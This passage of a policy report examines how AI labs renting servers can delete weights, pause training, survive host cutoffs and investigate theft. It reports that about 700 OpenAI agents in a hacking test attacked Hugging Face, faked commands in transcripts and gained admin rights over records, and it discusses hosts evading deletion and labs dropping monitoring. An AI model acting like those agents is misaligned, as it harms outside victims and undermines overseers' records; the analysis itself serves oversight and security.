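3. The lab has the servers switched off for several minutes, because ordinary memory chips lose their contents without power.
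4. The lab destroys its own copies of the key, including backups. This makes the encrypted files useless wherever they are, even on a drive that a technician took away for repair last year.
5. The lab wipes or shreds any drive that might hold unencrypted weights, for example in a crash report.

Confidential computing makes the second and third steps more reliable. The processor discards a virtual machine's memory encryption key when the machine shuts down, so anything left in main memory is unreadable. The GPU is less secure. Gu and colleagues found that a host might be able to fake the GPU's signal that it has finished erasing its memory.

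A host that runs an ordinary hypervisor could also defeat the whole procedure by saving a virtual machine's memory, including the weights, to disk and then reporting that it had shut the machine down. The lab would see the server go silent, just as it would after a real shutdown. On bare metal the host has no such simple way to save the memory, though it could still have copied the weights earlier by other means.

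### What proof of deletion a lab can get

Copying a file doesn't change the original, so even a perfect inspection of the rented servers can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. The lab can get evidence for narrower claims.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate from the host | The host says that it deleted the data, and is liable if it lied | A false or mistaken certificate |
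| The lab's record of destroying its key | Nobody can get the key from the lab any more | A key that someone took from a server's memory |
| Lab employees watching drives go through a shredder | Those particular drives are gone | Drives missing from the list |
| Overwriting test | The tested memory no longer holds the weights | Copies on any other device |

In an overwriting test, the lab sends a server enough random data to fill its memory, then sends a new random number and asks for a digest of the number and the data. The server can return the correct digest only if it still has all the data, which leaves no room for the weights. Filling the 0.64 terabytes of usable GPU memory in a server with eight H100s would take about 51 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. Testing 27,500 such servers one after another would take more than 16 days. The lab would also have to fill each server's main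 memory and drives, or the host could move the weights there first. It would also have to keep the server from fetching the answer from another machine. The test is therefore more practical for spot-checking a few servers than for clearing a whole site.

CoreWeave makes a zero-retention promise in the main text of its contract with OpenAI, but that text sets no deadline or method for erasing data. The promise is also "subject to applicable law", so a court could order CoreWeave to preserve data for a lawsuit. CoreWeave must also preserve "all related records and other evidence" after a security incident. After a break-in, OpenAI could therefore want a server wiped but also need it intact to find out who was responsible.

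The zero-retention promise survives the end of the agreement. If CoreWeave ends the contract because OpenAI breached it, a separate clause requires CoreWeave to remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before selling or transferring the servers. That clause doesn't mention servers CoreWeave keeps for itself. A lab should close this gap in a contract with SpaceX, which could use returned servers for Grok. A stronger clause would cover every returned server, set a deadline in hours, list the drives by serial number and let the lab's employees watch the drives being destroyed.

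### Pausing training or release

A lab can halt a training run by stopping the programs and saving a checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained weights and the running statistics needed to continue. The lab should move the checkpoint to its own storage and delete it from the host's disks, since a rival that took it could continue training with its own data. A run that hasn't started has no checkpoint to protect. Holding back a finished model is also simple, as long as the lab keeps the weights secret.

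Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A lab in that position may have to decide within hours, while it pays for thousands of idle machines.

### Why an idle machine still costs money

Labs often rent under take-or-pay terms, paying for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, largely through deals it couldn't cancel. The total has since grown, and in an amendment of November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according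 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Some of that sum is firmer than the rest. Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only for a breach by Microsoft, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. By contrast, Cape Fear Advisors reported that the amended filing of November 2 described $213.8 billion of arrangements as conditional or terminable.

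A short pause may cost less under the Google and Amazon contracts than these terms suggest. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference in a "true-up". Google's minimum runs from April 2026 to July 2033, and a six-week pause would take up about 1.6 percent of that time. If the true-up comes only at the end, Anthropic could use less capacity during the pause and more later without paying extra. If the true-up comes every year, Anthropic would have less time to catch up.

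SpaceX charges a monthly fee, so unused time there is probably lost. At $3.1 billion a month, leaving all of Anthropic's SpaceX capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion. Anthropic couldn't avoid this by giving notice to end its two SpaceX agreements. It can't give notice before January 2027 under one and March 2027 under the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and it would then have to keep paying for 90 days. At the full rate, those 90 days would cost about $9.2 billion.

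OpenAI would have similar trouble with CoreWeave. In the unredacted text of their agreement, either side can end it only for a serious breach or insolvency, so OpenAI couldn't end it just because it had decided to pause. OpenAI also can't sublet the machines without CoreWeave's consent. CoreWeave cancels the fees when it suspends the service for certain reasons, such as a court order, but it is unclear whether it would also cancel them for a suspension OpenAI requested itself. CoreWeave is unlikely to have agreed to that, because OpenAI could then pause at CoreWeave's expense.

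### Moving the machines to customers

A lab that pauses training can use the same GPUs to answer customers' questions, and OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave allows this. Anthropic puts its revenue at over twice its computing costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its third-quarter results show a lower ratio of about 1.7, with $17.0 billion of revenue and $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs. The table uses the lower ratio and assumes that Anthropic was using all its SpaceX machines for training before a six-week pause.

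| Share of the machines that customers use | Extra revenue | Rent not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.3 billion |
| A quarter | $1.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Half | $3.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| All | $7.3 billion | None, with $3.0 billion left over |

So Anthropic would break even if customers used about three-fifths of the machines. It might not find that many customers in six weeks, and the ratio may be too generous for SpaceX's machines if they are the short-term capacity that Anthropic pays extra for. But the ratio includes the cost of research machines that bring in no revenue, so a machine that serves customers should earn more than the average. The assumption that all the machines were training is also extreme. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 mainly to add inference capacity, so a pause in training might free few machines there.

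Moving machines to inference weakens security because it puts more copies of the current model on the host's hardware. A lab that paused because it feared theft should prefer to use the freed machines at its most trusted host, or for safety research that doesn't require its best model.

Stopping service would cost far more than pausing training. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $7.8 billion in revenue over six weeks without customers. About $8.2 billion of its obligations would fall due in the same six weeks, if the $70.7 billion it owes for the year after September 2026 were spread evenly. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive this. But many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, and some wouldn't come back. A lab may therefore be most reluctant to take a model out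 of service, even though that is technically the easiest step.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also argued that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

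*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation in full. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He considered a pause of six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

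Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It kept its existing models available and moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay went further than some readers of Anthropic's stock-market filing had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would invite outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

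The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed the decision but expected it to achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that postponing the run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Only one training run is postponed, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can still improve their methods on existing models, so the run may start six weeks late but with better methods than it would have had in November.

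The group expected more from Anthropic's other new rule, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept to this rule as AI took over more of the research, the group expected the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to every new model. But like the group, the paper found that research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

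These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and they don't measure whether the delay achieves Anthropic's main stated purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to secure its servers before more valuable weights exist, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Anthropic could support that claim by publishing what it had changed by January, including at the sites it rents.

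Anthropic didn't need permission from SpaceX or any other host to hold off on starting the run, and SpaceX had no way to start it. There was also no checkpoint to move or delete. Not starting a run is the easiest kind of pause to carry out on rented hardware, so this decision offers little evidence about whether Anthropic could quickly remove its weights from Colossus.

The rent kept rising during the delay. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft began in November, and it expected SpaceX to deliver the last of its capacity in December. Anthropic had enough customers to put those machines to use, and investors didn't seem alarmed. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh, although one morning's price reflects other news too. A pause would be harder to sustain if demand fell, because Anthropic would be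 paying for machines that neither customers nor researchers were using. Its managers would then have a strong reason to resume training, even if the safety work wasn't finished.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that the run hasn't started. In June, the company said that an industry-wide pause would require a credible way to show that labs had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A host could help verify a pause, because a large training run produces different patterns of power use and network traffic than inference does. But the host would have to be able to recognize such a run, and Anthropic would have to let it report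 what it saw. Even then, one host could vouch only for its own site, and Anthropic rents from at least six companies.

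## When the host can cut the lab off

A host can stop a lab's work by switching off the power or the network. Encryption keeps the weights secret but doesn't prevent a shutdown. A contract can't physically prevent one either, but it determines when the host may lawfully cut the lab off and what the host owes if it does so unlawfully. To keep working after a cutoff, the lab needs spare machines elsewhere.

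### When a host may suspend service

CoreWeave's two filed contracts and Amazon's standard agreement set very different rules for suspension (a temporary halt of service) and termination (the end of the contract).

| | OpenAI with CoreWeave | Meta with CoreWeave | AWS's standard agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension over a security problem | Only if OpenAI asks | Yes, in CoreWeave's "sole discretion" | Yes, if AWS reasonably sees a risk |
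| Suspension over unlawful or banned use | No | Not by itself, but CoreWeave may terminate for a serious breach that Meta doesn't fix | Yes |
| Government pressure | A court order or a regulator's binding demand | An order, demand or request that requires suspension | AWS may terminate at once to comply with "requests of governmental entities" |
| Suspension over unpaid bills | Only for undisputed bills, after time to pay | Yes, and even for outdated billing details | Yes |
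| Termination by the host without cause | No | No | Yes, on 30 days' notice |
| After termination | Service continues for a transition period | Nothing in the main text | Files stay retrievable for 30 days, unless AWS ended the contract for cause |

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only for reasons on a short list. Besides the reasons in the table, the list includes outages both companies have agreed to and events beyond CoreWeave's control. If OpenAI used the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave could make OpenAI cover claims from third parties but couldn't end the contract for that reason. The length of the transition period is blacked out, so it is unclear how much time OpenAI would have to move.

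The list is less strict than it looks, because events beyond CoreWeave's control include "government actions or restrictions". CoreWeave might therefore suspend service because of a government measure that wasn't a formal order, though it would have to show that it couldn't reasonably get around the measure.

CoreWeave has more freedom to suspend service under its contract with Meta, which lets it do so solely to protect the security of its own network. The suspension must be temporary, but the contract's main text sets no time limit.

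AWS can suspend an ordinary customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use endangers its services "or any third party". The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would have met that test. AWS may also keep charging the customer during the suspension.

The three agreements differ just as much in what a wrongful cutoff would cost the host. AWS excludes liability when its services are unavailable, and CoreWeave may suspend Meta for the listed reasons "without incurring obligation or liability". If CoreWeave deliberately cut off OpenAI in breach of their contract, a court might well call it willful misconduct, and CoreWeave would then owe OpenAI uncapped damages for lost revenue. The risk of those damages probably protects OpenAI better than the list of permitted reasons does.

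### Two customers whose hosts withdrew

AWS suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, in January 2021. Three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend service the following night because Parler wasn't removing posts that encouraged violence. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of such posts over several weeks. Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but a federal judge found that the contract let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately, and she declined to order AWS to restore it. Parler took about five weeks to get back online with a smaller host.

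AWS's current agreement is slightly more lenient. AWS can now terminate it immediately for a customer's breach only if the breach can't be fixed or remains unfixed 30 days after a suspension. Under these terms, AWS could still have taken Parler offline the same night.

Microsoft moved more slowly in 2025. In August, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in late September disabled some of the storage and AI services the Israeli defense ministry was using. It said it had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article, so losing the services may have done little to disrupt its work.

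A lab in Parler's position couldn't count on a court to restore service in time. Its other hosts might drop it too, since Parler's chief executive said other suppliers had dropped the company on the same day. Spare machines at a second host help only if that host doesn't withdraw for the same reason.

### How SpaceX can end its agreements

AWS and Microsoft objected to what their customers were doing. SpaceX will be able to end its agreements with Anthropic without giving a reason, but it can't do so yet. The terms, as the companies and Musk have described them, changed several times in 2026.

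| Date | Who described the terms | When either side may leave | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX, in its first public filing | On 90 days' notice | August 2026 |
| May 28 | Musk, on X | A 180-day lease with 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 |
| June | SpaceX, in its amended filing and final prospectus | On 90 days' notice, after three months | Early November 2026 |
| October 26 | Anthropic, in its own filing | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other | Early April and late May 2027 |

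The wording Willison (2026) quoted from the first filing mentioned no initial period. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) added the three-month initial period in June, and Cape Fear Advisors compared those terms with Anthropic's in October. Musk's 180 days fit the June version, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days.

Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. "I thought we might need the compute back at some point," he wrote, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX also told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to "our own internal initiatives if needed in the future". Anthropic could therefore lose Colossus for reasons unrelated to safety, such as SpaceX wanting the machines for Grok. Forlini reports that Anthropic gave its own investors a similar warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs".

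The short notice period also helped SpaceX keep the agreements private, so the public has only the companies' summaries of them. On May 29 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX answered that it didn't have to. It said its business wasn't substantially dependent on them, since either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

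The October terms protect Anthropic more than the June terms. Neither side can give notice before January, so SpaceX would need another contractual ground to stop service before April. After that, Anthropic is protected only for the length of the notice period.

### Musk's claim that he can take the computers back

Musk has claimed a broader right. In May he wrote that SpaceX would rent computers to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", but could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

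The exit terms in SpaceX's May and June filings, and those that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's October filing, mention no such right. They describe only the notice period and the months before it. The unpublished agreements could still contain one, perhaps in an acceptable-use policy like those attached to CoreWeave's contracts. If the agreements don't, Musk's post doesn't create one, because one side generally can't add a term to a signed contract by announcing it.

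Musk may have meant only that SpaceX could give notice if it disapproved of Claude. In that case his claim is accurate but less dramatic, since Anthropic would have at least 90 days to move. If he meant an immediate cutoff, the public record doesn't show whether a court would side with him, though Anthropic's lawyers can read the agreements. Either way, SpaceX's technicians could turn off the power before a court considered the dispute.

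### How a threat could change a safety commitment

A host can gain from threatening to cut a lab off even if it never does so. Suppose Anthropic asks to put its own cameras and inspectors at Colossus II, and SpaceX replies that it would rather find another tenant. Anthropic could then give up the machines, or accept weaker protection for its model weights and adjust its security promises to match. SpaceX could also ask Anthropic to leave a security failure at the site out of a public risk report, or to change how Claude answers questions where Musk thinks Claude is biased.

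Such pressure wouldn't always weaken safety. Musk says he wants his tenants' AI to be good for humanity, so he might demand stricter testing. Even then, a competitor would decide part of Anthropic's policy.

How far Anthropic could resist SpaceX depends on which company would recover faster from a split. Anthropic as a whole brings in $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing. At that ratio, losing all of SpaceX's machines would cost it about $5.3 billion a month in revenue and save it $3.1 billion in rent, for a net loss of $2.2 billion a month, or $13 billion over six months. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for every month the machines stood empty. Anthropic would lose about four times as much as SpaceX if it took six months to replace the machines and SpaceX found new tenants within one, but SpaceX would lose more if both took six months.

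The shortage of computers favors SpaceX, because it could easily find another tenant while Anthropic struggled to replace the machines. Anthropic has signed for a lot of other capacity, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that much of it won't arrive until after SpaceX can give notice. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027 toward the $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or that a party could still terminate. Nscale still has to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility.

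The threat should therefore be strongest in the first half of 2027 and weaken as other machines arrive. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX before any other supplier because Anthropic means to replace its expensive short-term capacity. SpaceX could also lose its other large tenant, Google. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google can leave on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. It might do so if it saw SpaceX using computers to dictate a competitor's policies.

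Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a host's threat had worked. Anthropic regularly revises its safety policy and writes its own explanations, so a change made under pressure could look like any other. Anthropic could promise to disclose whether a host had asked for a change. It could also seek a contract clause that forbids the host from making service conditional on Anthropic's safety policy, except where the law requires such a condition.

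### What a sudden cutoff would do

If SpaceX cut Anthropic off overnight, Claude subscribers would probably notice first, since the capacity was, according to The Deep Dive, mainly for them. Anthropic could bring back the usage limits it lifted in May, and could also move customers onto machines it uses for research. It spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers in the first half of 2026, and several times that on research and future models, according to Kahn.

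Anthropic already has software for moving its work to other providers. Forlini reports that the company spent years building a system that assigns work to different providers' machines, including Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. Replacing all of SpaceX's computing capacity would still take machines away from research, including safety research.

Losing computing power would also give the lab a reason to cut monitoring. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of computing to run its models and 20 to monitor them, the ratio OpenAI estimated for its own system. If a host takes away 40 percent of the total, 72 units remain, which at the same ratio is 60 for models and 12 for monitoring. By switching off the monitoring, the lab could serve a fifth more customers while it was turning many away. The lab should decide in advance to keep monitoring on, and should also decide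 which customers will lose service first.

If a lab ran all its monitors at Colossus and some of the monitored models elsewhere, a cutoff at Colossus would leave those models running unmonitored. The lab can avoid this by spreading the monitors across several sites and setting each model to stop when its monitor doesn't respond.

How the host cuts service also affects security. If SpaceX disconnected the network but left the power on, the GPUs would still hold the weights, and Anthropic couldn't erase them remotely. A lab should therefore ask for a contract clause requiring the host to let the lab erase its machines before a suspension. In an emergency, the clause should instead require the host to cut the power as well as the network.

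A lab with more hosts needs less spare capacity. If it splits its work equally between two hosts, it must leave half of its machines free to survive losing one host. With four hosts, it needs to leave only a quarter free. But each extra host adds technicians and administrators who might steal the weights. The lab should at least prepare and inspect its spare sites beforehand, or a cutoff may force it to load its weights onto machines that nobody has checked.

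Anthropic's planned data centers won't remove the risk of a cutoff, because the outside partners that manage the sites could stop the machines too. But a partner that doesn't develop AI models would have no use of its own for Anthropic's machines.

### Pressure from the Pentagon

A government can pressure many hosts at once, which makes spare capacity less useful. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept restrictions. After Anthropic declined to remove its guardrails, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

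When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the decision in February 2026, he said that no company working with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting computers to Anthropic, since all three have military contracts. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in military contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said that customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and they continued to supply Anthropic with computers.

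SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic in May, while the dispute was in court. SpaceX also depends on the military, and flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches in 2025. So the designation didn't frighten hosts away, though all of them also had money to lose by leaving. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and SpaceX was about to collect more than a billion dollars a month.

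The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon issued under two laws. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that one version was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

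Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost military business over them. Losing its computers would have been much worse. Whether officials could cause that without a court order depends partly on the lab's contract with its host. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave generally requires a court order or a binding demand before CoreWeave can cut OpenAI off, though CoreWeave might try to rely on the clause about government restrictions instead. AWS's standard terms let it terminate service immediately at a government's request, with no guaranteed period for the customer to retrieve its files. A lab that expects to disagree with a government should negotiate for OpenAI's wording without the exception for government restrictions.

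### Should a host be able to stop a dangerous lab?

A host's power to cut off a lab can also protect the public. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that governments should regulate AI through the companies that supply computing power. Advanced models need so much computing that few companies can supply it, and those companies already know who their large customers are. Under the proposal, they would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by limiting or ending a violator's access.

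The companies could do some of this without reading a customer's data, as Microsoft did when it reviewed Unit 8200's use of its cloud from its own business records. Power use and network traffic can reveal a large training run, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI later proposed that governments require inference providers to secure their systems, which covers only the first of the four jobs. Enforcement is more contentious, but it could matter most in an emergency. If a lab's AI agents were attacking other companies and the lab was slow to react, the host might be the only one able to stop them within minutes. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives CoreWeave little room to do this. CoreWeave could see an attack leaving its network and still have to wait for a request from OpenAI or an official order.

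A rival host is a poor judge of when to cut the lab off, because it may profit from stopping a competitor. But it would also lose the lab's rent, which gives it a reason to overlook real danger. Heim and colleagues had in mind companies that enforce public rules under government oversight, whereas Musk claimed that SpaceX could act on its own view of what harms humanity.

A contract could allow emergency stops without giving the host that much discretion. For example, it could let the host suspend the affected machines for 24 hours if their traffic showed an attack on outsiders, and require a neutral expert or a regulator to agree to anything longer. The host would have to preserve the lab's logs and pay damages if it had acted in bad faith. SpaceX could use this clause to stop a runaway Claude agent immediately, but not to take back Colossus because Musk disliked Claude's answers.

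## Getting evidence from the host after an incident

Suppose Anthropic suspects that someone has copied Claude's weights from a server at Colossus. Anthropic has its own logs, but SpaceX owns the server and the building and employs the people who work there. Anthropic would have to learn what SpaceX knows, save the evidence on the machines, get into the building, bring in outside investigators and report to the authorities. It would need SpaceX's cooperation for most of this. The companies' agreements are private, so the two contracts CoreWeave filed are again the best guide to what a lab can negotiate.

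### What the host has to report

| | OpenAI with CoreWeave | Meta with CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Loss of confidential information, or access to it by an unauthorized party; unauthorized entry to a subcontractor's facility | Unauthorized or accidental loss, use, disclosure of or access to confidential information; a failure of safeguards that counts as a breach under privacy and security laws |
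| Host's notice to the customer | Without undue delay; CoreWeave blacked out the limit | Immediately; CoreWeave blacked out the limit, and a shorter one in data protection law takes priority |
| Customer's notice to the host | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours | Promptly |
| Evidence | CoreWeave must preserve it | No such duty in the main text |
| Who investigates | CoreWeave leads on its own systems, OpenAI on what it runs on them | The main text doesn't say |
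| Who may speak publicly | No special rule for incidents; the general confidentiality terms apply | CoreWeave needs Meta's approval, even to tell regulators, unless data protection law requires a statement |

Neither definition covers mere suspicion. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave must watch for suspicious activity, including unauthorized access to its facilities, but must notify OpenAI only once it knows of an actual incident. A technician who installed an interposer might leave no trace except a few unexplained minutes in the door log, which CoreWeave would not have to report. A lab should therefore ask for notice of specific events, such as a cabinet opened without a repair order or a missing drive.

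The definitions also differ in how well they cover theft by the host's own staff. Meta's includes unauthorized "use", so it clearly applies to an employee who misuses access that came with the job. OpenAI's applies only if the employee counts as an "unauthorized party". It also excludes losses caused by a breach of the agreement by "such Party". "Such Party" presumably means the owner of the information, so that OpenAI can't blame CoreWeave for OpenAI's own carelessness. But the wording is loose enough that a host accused of theft could argue that its own breaches don't count as incidents either.

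A host may still prefer to keep quiet, but OpenAI's contract removes one reason for silence, because giving notice doesn't count as admitting fault.

### Saving memory and disks

A server's memory may hold the best evidence of a theft, such as a program that shouldn't be there, and that evidence is lost when the power goes off. The lab should therefore disconnect a suspect server from users and other machines but leave it running. On bare metal, the lab can copy the memory without anyone's consent, because it controls the operating system. If the server uses confidential computing, an outside investigator would need the lab's help to read the memory. The lab shouldn't ask the host to make the copy, because the copy would contain the model's weights.

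Limits on outgoing data slow the transfer of a copy of a server's memory. A server with eight H100s typically has about two terabytes of main memory, which would take about 56 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. The lab could instead write the copy to an encrypted drive at the site and have an employee collect it, or lift the limit for that one transfer while someone watches.

The lab needs the host's consent to collect any physical evidence. Under OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI owns its data, but CoreWeave owns the drives, the management controllers and the memory modules. CoreWeave's duty to preserve evidence should cover a suspicious device found in a memory slot. Meta would have to rely more on general American law, which requires a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Either lab should ask the host to stop repairs, firmware updates and automatic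 deletion for the suspect cabinet and those around it. Otherwise a technician could throw away the evidence during a routine repair.

Asking the host for evidence could also warn the thief. The lab should first copy everything it can reach itself, then contact a senior lawyer at the host rather than the site's administrators. But OpenAI can't wait long, because it must tell CoreWeave about an incident affecting CoreWeave's systems within 72 hours of learning of it.

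### Entering the building and questioning staff

Neither contract's main text gives the customer a right to enter the building, even after an incident. CoreWeave must "cooperate fully" with OpenAI in an investigation. OpenAI could argue that this includes giving it access to the building and staff, but CoreWeave could argue that sending records is enough. If the host rents the building, its landlord may also have to agree to the visit.

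The host's employees can refuse to talk to the lab. Their employer can order them to cooperate and fire them if they don't, but the police can't force a suspect to answer questions. The police can enter without the host's consent if they have a search warrant, but to get one they have to persuade a judge that a crime has probably occurred. The lab can also sue and ask the court to order the host to hand over evidence, which usually takes weeks or months.

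OpenAI's contract makes CoreWeave "primarily responsible" for investigating its own systems and OpenAI for investigating the environment it runs on them. This division works well for an ordinary break-in, because each company knows its own equipment. But if someone stole the weights from beneath the operating system, most of the evidence would be in CoreWeave's management controllers, wiring and door records. CoreWeave would lead the part of the investigation where its own staff were the suspects. It has to consult OpenAI, but its managers would choose who examines the machines. They could unknowingly choose the thief, as Ubiquiti did with Nickolas Sharp.

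Meta's contract doesn't assign anyone to lead the investigation, so the two companies would have to decide who leads it during a crisis. A better clause would name an outside forensic firm in advance and put it in charge as soon as the evidence pointed to the host's staff, without further consent from either company. SpaceX might prefer this too, since Anthropic's engineers could learn something about Grok while searching Colossus II.

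### What outside investigators need

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much outsiders depend on the company that holds the records. During a test of their hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the platform, coordinating through an improvised message board. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

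The researchers needed complete records, but OpenAI initially gave them only about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. To check whether the records were now complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Investigators at a rented site could similarly test the host's records by sampling repairs from the lab's logs and checking whether the host's door records show a technician arriving for each.

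The records also had to be trustworthy. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing.

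OpenAI controlled the terms of the investigation. It set the dates the researchers could examine, excluded the later break-in to its own systems, and could remove nonpublic information from their report. The researchers could request data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that some editorial decisions took account of the risk that AI companies might stop inviting outsiders. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for "NTSB-level access" instead. The NTSB, which investigates American plane crashes, can enter a site and examine the wreckage without the airline's consent.

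Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence. It hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). A lab and its host could similarly each have only part of the evidence. OpenAI could let the researchers into its offices and records without another company's permission, but investigators at Colossus would need Anthropic's permission to see its logs and SpaceX's permission to inspect the building.

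### Reporting to the authorities

METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months. Labs legally have much less time to report.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty in the EU's AI Act |
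| Is a theft of weights enough? | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury | Yes |
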